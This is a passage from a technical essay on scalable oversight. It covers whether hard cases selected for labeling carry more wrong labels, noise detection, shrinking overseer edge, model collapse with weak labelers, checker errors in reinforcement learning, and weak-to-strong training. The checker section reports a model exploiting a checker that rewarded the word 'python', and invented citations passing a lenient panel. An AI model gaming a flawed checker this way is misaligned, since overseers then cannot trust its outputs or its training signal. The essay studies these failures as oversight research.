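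Nobody can list the surviving rules for a large network, so a developer would have to approximate them, perhaps with several separately trained models. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether uncertainty sampling works without the guarantees. A developer can limit the possible loss by using half of the labels on randomly chosen cases and keeping those cases as a separate sample. Training a model on that half alone takes at most twice as many labels in total as ordinary random sampling would need to reach the same accuracy. The developer can also use the random sample to check whether the focused labels improved on that model.

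## Whether hard cases carry more wrong labels, and whether these can be found

The cases an active learner chooses get extra wrong labels only if the overseer also finds them hard. If a developer instead selects cases because the model contradicts their labels, as AdaBoost does, the selected cases will have extra wrong labels even if the overseer finds every case equally easy.

### Why disagreements collect wrong labels

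Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 1 percent of the time. An overseer labels the same questions and is wrong 2 percent of the time. The overseer's error rate is the same on every kind of question, and its errors are independent of the model's. The developer treats each disagreement as a model failure and trains on the overseer's answer.

Out of 10,000 questions, the model alone is wrong on 98 and the overseer alone on 198. Both are wrong on about 2 more, where they agree because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The developer therefore sees 296 apparent failures. In 198 of them, or 67 percent, the model is right and the label is wrong. If the developer trained on all 10,000 labels instead, the noise rate would be 2 percent.

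| Model's error rate | Real failures per 10,000 | Overseer mistakes per 10,000 | Share of apparent failures that are overseer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 16% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The overseer is equally accurate in every row. As the model improves, it fails less often while the overseer makes as many mistakes as before, so labels that were accurate enough to correct a poor model can make a good model worse.

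Overseer mistakes can make up a larger share of the disagreements between overseer and model when their errors are not independent. Let m be the model's error rate, e the overseer's, and b the share of questions on which both are wrong. Overseer mistakes then make up (e − b)/(e + m − 2b) of the disagreements. If m is 1 percent and e is 2 percent, this share is 67 percent when errors are independent. If the overseer instead misses half of the model's errors, b is 0.5 percent and the share rises to 75 percent. The model errors that the overseer misses also never show up as disagreements.

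A second overseer helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With a 1 percent model error rate, a second overseer who is also wrong 2 percent of the time would confirm about 96 of the 98 real failures and repeat only 4 of the 198 mistakes. But if the model's error rate were 0.1 percent, about 29 percent of the confirmed failures would be overseer mistakes.

### Benchmarks that people have rechecked

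*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs labeled by the objects in them. In two separate projects, people relabeled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that classifiers get wrong. The table uses the relabeling that Guo treats as primary.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
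|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One common classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four particular models all fail | 10.8% | 41% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The selection removes an image if any classifier predicts its recorded label, which happens much less often when that label is wrong. Guo expresses this as θ = πc/f, where θ is the share of wrong labels among the images kept, π is their share in the whole set, f is the fraction of all images kept, and c is the fraction of mislabeled images kept. For the strictest selection, the figures imply that c is about 21 percent, while fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labeled images remain. Such a selection is meant to find correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, but these made up only 11 percent of the images kept.

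CIFAR-10, a set of small images, has far fewer label errors, and its classifiers are more accurate. Only 0.8 percent of its labels conflict with the most common human vote. Yet about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest selections were mislabeled. This fits the arithmetic, since fewer of a more accurate model's disagreements with the labels are real failures.

The result in physics was even more lopsided. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The experts attributed only 12 of these failures, about 5 percent, to the model. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Together these make up about 95 percent of the failures, but the match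 with the 95 percent in the calculation is a coincidence, because many of these errors were not random. For example, one grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, and it would make the same error every time.

Careful checking after hard cases are selected seems to prevent a buildup of wrong labels. To build ImageNet-A, people took photographs that a classifier got wrong and picked out the clear images of a single object. In a sample from the finished benchmark, Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 10 percent of the images the annotator could decide, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The sample was small, and the annotator marked 60 of its 200 images unclear.

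These results come from test sets, so applying them to training data is an inference. But the selection step is the same, and Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing against a flawed benchmark risks reinforcing incorrect behavior.

### Estimates for preference data

For preference data, the share of wrong labels is much less certain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for five widely used datasets, including 39 percent for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

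| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |

Pan and colleagues obtained these numbers with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels which conflict with a model's predictions. Nobody rechecked the flagged labels by hand, so the figures measure disagreement between a model and the labels, and the model may be wrong.

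The 39 percent may also include labels that are not wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports 161,000 pairs in the HH-RLHF training set, while Pan and colleagues report 321,600 samples, almost exactly twice as many. Pan and colleagues probably treated each answer as a separate example. If so, the model had to guess whether an answer was the preferred one without seeing the other. When both answers to a prompt are good, one is still labeled "rejected", and a model that rates it highly will contradict that label although the overseer made no mistake. The 48 percent for SHP is close to what a model would produce if it could barely predict the labels.

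A low measured rate of wrong labels does not prove that the data are clean, because if a language model supplied the labels, another model checking them may make the same mistakes and flag none of them.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states that preference noise exceeds 20 percent in many datasets, but gives this as background, citing four earlier papers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They argue that many annotators have no settled preference to report and make one up on the spot. If so, it isn't clear what the correct label would be, and "error rate" may be the wrong term for the 18.6 percent figure.

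Relabeling a random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests having experts or a stronger model relabel 5 percent of the data, which for HH-RLHF is about 8,000 pairs. The developer still has to allow for the second labeler's mistakes. If the two sets of labels disagree on 20 percent of pairs and the second labeler is wrong on 5 percent, the original error rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or about 17 percent, provided the errors are independent.

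None of these estimates shows whether errors are more common on hard pairs. An average error rate of 17 percent could mean 17 percent on all pairs, or 5 percent on most pairs and 40 percent on the hardest third. A developer who buys labels mainly for hard pairs would get far more wrong labels in the second case.

### A controlled test with errors that rise with difficulty

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulates the second possibility on a small scale, comparing random sampling with uncertainty sampling. Hard cases could harm uncertainty sampling in two ways. The learner might acquire more wrong labels, which Uy calls exposure, or wrong labels near the boundary might do more damage than the same number elsewhere. Relabeling can reduce exposure, but harm from the labels' location would be an argument against the selection rule itself.

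Uy trained logistic regression, a simple linear model, on three public datasets of breast tumors (569 cases), banknotes (1,372) and signals from the MAGIC telescope (19,020). Each run began with 20 clean labels and added five at a time up to 120. Uy tested average error rates from 0 to 30 percent and repeated every condition with 100 random seeds.

In one version of the noise, every label was equally likely to flip. In the other, harder cases were more likely to flip. Difficulty was measured by how close a separate random-forest model came to an even split on the case. For example, if the average difficulty is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the average error rate is 10 percent, Uy's formula gives the clearest cases a 1 percent chance of a flip and the hardest a 31 percent chance. The chance of a flip stayed below 45 percent in every case.

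With clean labels, uncertainty sampling had higher balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) on all three datasets. Averaged over the range of budgets, its advantage was 1.77 percentage points on the tumor data, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on MAGIC. It kept an average advantage on every dataset under both kinds of noise, at noise rates up to 30 percent.

On the tumor data, label errors that became more common with difficulty reduced the advantage more than uniform errors did. The extra loss was 0.84 to 1.26 points at the six error rates from 2.5 to 20 percent. The other two datasets showed no clear difference at any error rate.

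To test the effect of where wrong labels fall separately from how many there are, Uy ran uncertainty sampling again under uniform noise, at a rate that gave the learner about the same final share of wrong labels as before. If errors near the boundary were especially harmful, accuracy should have been lower under the difficulty-dependent noise. No dataset showed this after correction for the number of tests. On MAGIC, accuracy was higher under the difficulty-dependent noise, by 1.38 points at an average error rate of 10 percent and by 1.89 points at 15 percent.

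Uy doesn't explain the reversal. It may come from the effect in Long and Servedio's four examples, where a wrong label on a clear-cut case distorts a linear model more than one near the boundary does, but the study did not test this. Uy also cautions that finding no effect doesn't prove that location never matters, because the control matched exposure only on average across seeds and only at the final budget.

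Two secondary results limit the advantage of uncertainty sampling. On clean tumor data, the advantage peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 with 400. On MAGIC, even with perfect labels, uncertainty sampling at 120 labels raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but lowered the share of true signals found by 3.2 points at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and by 9.2 points at 10 percent. A safety filter that must rarely block harmless requests operates at low false-alarm rates, so its developer should measure performance there.

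Uy's result is the best evidence here that focusing on hard cases can still work when errors are concentrated on them, but the study used only one small learner and simulated errors. It didn't test persistent errors, or cases selected because the label contradicted the model. It also doesn't show how wrong labels on difficult preference pairs affect a reward model, which should be tested by deliberately flipping the labels on such pairs.

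### Reading an example's error history

If hard cases do carry extra wrong labels, a developer would want to remove those labels and keep the rest, but a single round of training does little to help find them. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) notes that mislabeled examples tend to behave like correctly labeled ones near the decision boundary, and describes the usual loss-based measure as ineffective at separating the two.

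Tracking a model's predictions during training may be more useful for finding wrong labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) does this for images of skin lesions. On easy images with correct labels, the predictions mostly matched the label throughout training. On hard images with correct labels they fluctuated, and on mislabeled images they kept contradicting the label. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, could not reliably distinguish the last two groups.

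Detectors based on such histories can work very well on artificial noise. In one test from *LiLAW* (2025), half the labels in an image set with 100 classes were random errors. The AUM method, which averages each example's margin over training, ranked a randomly chosen mislabeled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one 97 percent of the time.

Detecting wrong labels is less useful when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while also flagging 10 percent of the correct labels. It flags 18 wrong labels and 98 correct ones. If the 98 are mostly hard cases, discarding everything flagged removes many of the hard cases the developer was looking for.

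*ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses error histories within gradient boosting, where each new decision tree fits the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it. It records the sign of each example's residual in every round as a string of ones and zeros, then measures how far the Lempel–Ziv method can compress the string. The idea is that the string will be regular for a hard but correctly labelled example and erratic for a wrongly labelled one.

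ITBoost weights each example by the size of its current residual times exp(−C), where C is the complexity of the example's history, rescaled in every round to run from 0 to 1. This reduces the influence of suspicious labels without removing it, since even the most erratic example keeps 37 percent of the weight it would otherwise have had.

Across five datasets without added noise, ITBoost's average accuracy was 93.4 percent. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, reached 88.6 percent, the best conventional booster 86.7 percent and AdaBoost 80.7 percent, all with default settings. Su and colleagues added noise to only one of the five datasets, Jasmine. ITBoost's performance there stayed high as noise increased, while that of the other methods declined. Su and colleagues did not compare ITBoost with RobustBoost or other boosters designed for noise, for which they found no maintained software.

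The method may not work as described. Su and colleagues use the logistic loss in their theory, so whatever the model predicts, the residual is always positive for an example labeled plus one and always negative for an example labeled minus one. Every history would then be a constant string, equally compressible whether the label is right or wrong. With squared error the sign can change, because a score can overshoot its target. But a wrong label that the model keeps contradicting, as happened with the skin images, would still leave an unbroken run of one sign, which ITBoost treats as trustworthy.

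Su and colleagues show that on the Jasmine dataset, a noisy example starts with the largest weight, which then declines steadily, so the method may detect something real. But the large gains on data with no added noise need an explanation. On the Bioresponse dataset, accuracy was 91.7 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the next best method, which is a large gain for a rule that reduces weights by a factor of at most 2.7. Until others reproduce these results, they are weak evidence that error histories can separate wrong labels from hard cases.

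Su and colleagues accept that their method fails on structured errors, because systematic or adversarial mistakes produce stable histories like those of true hard cases. They write that without clean validation data or other outside supervision, purely data-driven methods "cannot inherently distinguish such structured corruptions from genuine hard ...". A panel that approves every invented citation produces errors of this kind, as does a contractor who plants a consistent set of false labels.

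### Questions that a model cannot learn

Some cases are a poor use of labelling effort even when they are labelled correctly. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random sampling, and sometimes worse.

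To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer on each pass. For 25 to 30 percent of the examples, confidence stayed low. They judged labeling errors, which earlier researchers had blamed for such examples, too rare to account for so many. They inspected 100 of these examples from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognizable group. Some required reading a word in the picture, some required outside knowledge, and others were vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

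The active learners requested these questions early and in large numbers, because the models remained uncertain about them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly such questions, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random sampling. Removing 10 or 25 percent helped less. Karamcheti and colleagues had to train on the full set of labels to identify these questions, and a developer who is still choosing what to label doesn't have that set.

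Some of the questions were unlearnable only for the models of 2021. Vision–language models now routinely read words in photographs, so a question that was a waste to label then might be worth labeling today.

The labels also look less reliable than they did. One of the four datasets, VQA v2, has ten human answers per question and treats the most common as official. Guo found that on 19 percent of questions, fewer than half of the ten annotators had given the official answer. Among questions that six recent vision–language models all failed, the figure was 66 percent. These figures measure disagreement, and a disputed answer may still be acceptable, but they suggest that vague questions and unreliable labels overlap more than the 2021 analysis implied.

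### Using several models, and some clean labels

A label is suspect when many models agree on a different answer. If the question were correctly labeled and just hard, the models' wrong answers should be scattered, or stronger models should at least do better on it. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. It reproduces three of them, and in each the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. One of the three refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so the paper calls them candidates for review.

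*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) makes the comparison more systematic. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. Of the items that Land's method flagged, 81 percent were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. The method is useful for deciding what to recheck, but it groups errors with matters of opinion and can't expose a mistake that most of the models share.

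A developer can roughly test whether flagged preference labels are wrong by flipping them. Flipping should help if most flagged pairs have the wrong winner, but if most are right it does damage, and dropping the pairs would be safer. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared flipping with dropping. They flagged a pair when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, then trained the language model Llama3-8B on the resulting data. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's answers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

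| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs beat flipping them on all four datasets, and on three of them flipping was worse than doing nothing. Many of the flagged labels in those three were probably correct, or concerned a quality that the six reward models did not reward. Flipping helped on the fourth, HH-RLHF, which fits the suspicion that its labels contain many real errors. The evidence is indirect because the final judge was also a reward model and may have the same biases as the six.

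Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the same kind of conflict to choose which pairs people label. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then ranks the pairs by how well it agrees with each label. The language model's labels matched human judgment less often toward the bottom of the ranking, so most of the human effort goes there. With people labeling only 6 to 7 percent of the data, the method matched the accuracy of full human annotation. The gain depends on the human labels being better than the language model's on those pairs. The comparison uses human judgment as the standard, so it can't show where the people were wrong.

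Every way of separating wrong labels from hard cases eventually needs some labels that the developer has good reason to trust. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out that even a detector trained to recognize noise may not transfer to a new dataset without extra clean data. AI judges are not yet a dependable substitute for trusted labels. Guo asked two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find mislabeled images, and counted an image only when both called it mislabeled. They found 68 percent of the wrong labels among ImageNet images chosen for being hard, but only 1 of the 14 that a human annotator had identified in ImageNet-A.

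Trusted labels can help separate hard cases from wrongly labeled ones. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both human relabelings found the labeled object and nothing else. Another 36 models, not used in the selection, were right on 22 percent of the full group and 44 percent of the verified images. The verified images were still hard, but they made up less than 8 percent of the full group.

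## Whether overseers keep an edge on the cases that remain

Trusted labels help only if someone can judge the cases. In boosting, the weak learner must keep an edge over chance even in late rounds, when most of the weight is on examples that earlier rules misclassified. It is natural to infer that hard-case oversight likewise needs an overseer who still beats chance on the cases that remain after the model has learned the easy ones.

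Suppose an overseer is wrong on 5 percent of the easiest nine-tenths of a set of yes-or-no questions and on 55 percent of the hardest tenth. The overall error rate is 10 percent, but a developer who sends the overseer only the hardest tenth would get more correct answers by reversing every one.

### What a shrinking edge costs

Taking the majority of several labels helps less as the edge shrinks. If each of three independent labels is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. The last column of the table shows how many labels per case would reduce the majority's error to about 10 percent.

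| Error rate of one label | Edge | Error of a majority of three | Labels needed for about 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 10.4% | 3 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 21.6% | 9 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 35.2% | about 40 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 42.5% | about 160 |
| 49% | 0.01 | 48.5% | about 4,000 |

Once the edge is small, halving it roughly quadruples both the number of labels and the number of boosting rounds needed. For 1,000 examples, AdaBoost needs about 350 rounds with an edge of 0.1 and about 1,400 with an edge of 0.05.

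The table assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that three reviewers are all wrong on the same 10 percent of cases, and that each errs independently on about 11 percent of the rest. Each reviewer's overall error rate is still 20 percent, but the majority is now wrong 13.1 percent of the time. Adding more such reviewers can't bring that below 10 percent. If the reviewers share all their errors, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, the same as one reviewer.

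AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and cites one in which the votes of nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Sending only the failures to a weak labeler

The closest thing to a boosting theorem for overseers comes from Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*. A language model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs can get worse from one generation to the next, and they ask how little outside help prevents this. Their answer turns boosting around. Boosting combines a weak learner with good data, whereas they combine a strong learner with mostly bad data. Each round has five steps:

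1. The current model writes k answers to every prompt.
2. A quality check marks each answer as good or bad. If a prompt has a good answer, that answer joins the training data.
3. Prompts without a good answer go to a labeler, who writes one answer to each. At least a fraction β of these answers are good, but nobody checks which ones.
4. The labeler's answers join the training data too, good and bad alike. They share a fixed total weight, α.
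5. The developer trains the next model on all the data so far.

Here β serves as the edge, but Amin and colleagues measure it against a labeler who is always wrong, because free-form answers have no 50 percent chance level. A labeler with a β of 0.1 can be wrong nine times out of ten and still meet the requirement.

If the labeler gets a prompt wrong for several rounds and then right, the good answer still holds at least a fraction β of the training weight on that prompt. In every round, at least a fraction β of the failed prompts receive a good answer and leave the failed group. The fixed weight α is then spread over fewer prompts, so each answer to a prompt weighs at most 1 − β times as much as the next one. Summing these weights gives the bound.

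Amin and colleagues assume the trained model exactly reproduces the proportions in its data, so it now gives the good answer at least a fraction β of the time. With enough samples, the check will find that answer and add it again in each later round, until the good copies outweigh the bad ones.

Under the theorem, the final model answers a random prompt correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if two conditions hold. The number of rounds, T, must be at least ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1, and the model must write at least (2 ln T + ln n)/β answers to each of the n prompts in each round. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

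For 7,000 prompts, with ε and α both at 5 percent, an edge β of 0.1 requires 58 rounds with 170 answers per prompt per round. An edge of 0.01 requires 570 rounds with about 2,150 answers per prompt per round, which is about 125 times as many answers from the model in total.

### The check and the labeler

The theorem depends on two assumptions. One is that a quality check can easily and unambiguously sort every answer into good or bad. Arithmetic problems with known answers come close to meeting this assumption, but there is no such check for whether legal advice is sound. Amin and colleagues leave ambiguous and uncertain checks to future work.

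The other assumption is that the labeler gets at least a fraction β right on any set of prompts. This is demanding, even though the labeler may succeed only on the easiest prompts in each set, because it must also hold for the prompts left after many rounds, when the easiest are gone. Taken literally, the assumption covers even a set of one prompt, which the labeler must then get right. For a developer who is satisfied with 95 percent accuracy, the condition has to hold only until about 2.5 percent of the prompts remain.

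Amin and colleagues explain why β might collapse. They consider a simpler scheme in which the developer keeps sending failed prompts back to the labeler and saves whatever passes the check. In theory, this scheme needs about as few rounds as their algorithm. They doubt it would work, because human labelers who can solve the easiest coding prompts would probably solve a far smaller share of the rest.

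They expect their own algorithm to do better because the model improves between rounds, so a person can repair a nearly correct draft instead of starting from scratch. This is plausible for code that is one line away from working. But the theorem only assumes it, and a better draft can contain mistakes that are harder to see.

### What focusing added in the experiments

Amin and colleagues tested the algorithm for five rounds on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 7,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and 374 short Python tasks from MBPP. The original Gemma model also served as the labeler. It had a fixed number of tries per round (56,000 for the math problems), split evenly among the prompts it received.

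In setting A, the labeler returned every correct answer it found for a question, or one random wrong answer if it found none. In setting B, half of all returned answers were wrong. For comparison, another version of the algorithm sent the labeler the same number of random prompts instead of the failed ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with one try per problem.

| Training method | Math, training | Math, test | Python, training | Python, test |
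|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| Own answers, unchecked | 13.9 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| Own answers that pass the check | 49.7 | 37.1 | 62.6 | 32.0 |
| With labeler A, random prompts | 54.2 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 33.4 |
| With labeler A, failed prompts | 57.4 | 44.6 | 69.0 | 32.8 |
| With labeler B, random prompts | 50.9 | 42.6 | 55.6 | 31.8 |
| With labeler B, failed prompts | 54.4 | 43.8 | 65.8 | 31.6 |

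Focusing on failed prompts raised training accuracy in all four comparisons, by 3 points in math and 9 or 10 in Python. The benefit was smaller on new problems, at 2.6 and 1.2 points in math (about 34 and 16 of the 1,319 test problems) and slightly negative in Python. Amin and colleagues call random selection a strong baseline and suggest that the Python set was too small for the model to generalize. In math, adding a labeler helped more on new problems than having it focus on failed prompts did.

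With focusing, the labeler's accuracy on the prompts it received stayed roughly constant in math but fell in Python, even though the labeler had more tries per question in each round. So the labeler kept its edge on the remaining cases only in math.

Even that result overstates the labeler's accuracy, because the experiment used the answer key to pick out the labeler's correct tries, so more tries could only help. A human overseer with more time per case benefits only if they can recognize a right answer when they reach one.

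### When the check errs

Real checks are sometimes wrong, including the one in the Python experiment. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the original MBPP tests accept 15 percent of the base-model programs that more extensive tests reject. On inspection, though, only about half of such programs were wrong.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, drop the assumption that the checker is perfect. Their checker uses an estimate of the truth, which may be wrong, and accepts any data point close enough to it. They analyze a linear regression model that is repeatedly retrained on the outputs of its own that pass the check. Early rounds can improve the model, because discarding extreme values reduces random error. In the long run the model converges on the checker's estimate, and a stricter checker changes only how fast this happens.

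For example, let the true value be 10 and the checker's belief 11. A model that starts at 14 improves until it reaches 11 and then stalls. A model that starts at 7 improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse and also ends at 11. The developer of the second model would like to stop at 10, but can't tell when the model gets there without a source more accurate than the checker.

A model can still improve a lot when the check used to filter its training data is flawed. In one experiment, Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000.

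*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a counterpart of the edge for reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker passes or fails each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The counterpart, J, is the share of correct answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. When correct and wrong answers are equally common, J is twice the edge.

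In Rad and colleagues' idealized analysis, wrong answers die out if J is positive, and noise only slows this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over, and if J is zero there is no systematic change. They also trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial checking errors, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

The equation describes one prompt at a time, so a checker with a good average J can still fail on hard prompts. A checker with a J of 0.6 on nine prompts out of ten and −0.2 on the tenth averages 0.52, but training would still push the model toward wrong answers on the tenth, unless what it learns from the other prompts carries over. The equation also implies that a model which never produces a correct answer to a prompt won't learn to, however good the checker is. An outside labeler like the one in *Escaping Collapse* can supply the missing answer.

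All this assumes that the checker errs at random among correct answers and at random among incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to trigger other errors. In one controlled study they describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" left a model with 0.6 percent accuracy on arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. The experimenters had to use a correct checker on every second training step to prevent this collapse. A panel that approves every invented citation makes this kind of error, since a model can add invented citations to any answer.

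### Checkers on hard problems

Whether checkers keep J above zero on hard problems is an empirical question. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in math, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

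Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct answers checkers rejected rose with difficulty, from 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter of problems to 49 percent for the hardest. The share of wrong answers checkers caught didn't change consistently with difficulty, but it fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models writing the answers got stronger, because stronger models made mistakes that were harder to spot.

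J is positive only if the share of correct answers a checker passes and the share of wrong answers it catches add up to more than 100 percent. To have a positive J, a checker that passes 51 percent of correct answers must catch more than 49 percent of wrong ones, and a checker that catches only 17 percent of wrong answers must pass more than 83 percent of correct ones. These two extremes come from separate comparisons, so they don't prove that any checker lost its edge on hard problems answered by strong writers, but they make it a real possibility.

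Zhou and colleagues found that using a stronger checker did not always help. When the writer was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Today's models are far better than both, so the exact rates are out of date. The effect of the writer's strength may last longer, because writers and checkers improve together.

### Boosting the overseers themselves

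An early experiment applied AdaBoost to the overseers (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*). It used weak-to-strong training, a setup OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, in which a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher). The teacher stands in for humans supervising a model more capable than they are. In this experiment, the teacher was GPT-2 small, the students were larger versions of GPT-2, and the task was to judge whether an answer to a science question was correct. Guessing would score 0.5.

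The successive AdaBoost teachers scored 0.685, 0.638 and 0.52. Scores fell more slowly with gradient boosting, from 0.692 to 0.542 over five teachers. The table shows the combined teachers and their students, along with bagging, which doesn't focus on mistakes.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before boosting | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.685 |
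| After AdaBoost | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.676 |
| After gradient boosting | 0.695 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.679 |
| Before bagging | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.676 | 0.682 |
| After bagging | 0.689 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.682 |

AdaBoost barely improved the teacher, and all three students did slightly worse. Bagging started from a weaker baseline but improved the teacher by almost 3 points and two of the students by 1 or 2.

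The training losses are better evidence that the edge disappeared than the falling scores, because a later AdaBoost rule is supposed to specialize in the leftover questions and may do badly on ordinary ones. Sang and colleagues report that the later teachers struggled to reduce their loss even on the reweighted data. They attribute this to the concentration on difficult examples, which they say kept the teachers from learning the general features of the data. Another, simpler reason may be that the first teacher failed on questions because it didn't know the science, and giving those questions more weight wouldn't teach a small model the missing facts.

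### When a student should trust its teacher

Later work on weak-to-strong training often does the opposite of boosting by discarding the teacher's least reliable labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network that uses a teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the teacher's label is correct. They fit the network on questions with known answers, apply it to new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

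On chess puzzles, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters found the best move 6.9 percent of the time. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 38.1 percent after training on a random selection of that teacher's labels and 44.1 percent after training on the trusted ones. Training on the same number of official solutions gave 39.9 percent. Repeating the process through a chain of students, each teaching the next, raised accuracy to 48.2 percent. Results were weaker in another model family, where the largest student reached 41.5 percent with trusted labels and 54.5 percent with official solutions.

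The trust function mostly picked easier puzzles. To test whether this explained the gains, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty, without selecting for correct labels. Training on these puzzles raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 27.0 to 29.7 percent but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1 to 35.9 percent, so easier puzzles alone don't explain the larger student's gain.

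These results suggest that a strong student can surpass its overseer by learning from reliable labels on easier cases, even if the overseer has no edge on hard ones. But in one test, the filter had to discard 84 percent of the pool to keep wrong labels below 10 percent. Training the trust function also requires some correct labels, and the function worked less well when the task format changed.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to discarding hard cases when they worked with math problems. They sampled ten answers per question from the teacher and kept the questions on which most answers agreed. Stricter agreement thresholds gave more accurate labels but lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and beyond a certain point the student got worse.

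They had the trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained the original strong model again on both sets. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 75.2 percent with unfiltered labels, 80.3 percent after filtering and 81.5 percent after the hard questions were added back, so filtering produced most of the gain. Consistency is a weak check, because a student that makes the same mistake every time will pass it.

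The most accurate teacher isn't always the best choice either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that for linear students, the effect of a teacher's errors depends on whether the student can represent them. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. By analogy, an overseer whose mistakes are scattered may be a better teacher than a more accurate one whose mistakes follow a pattern the student can copy.

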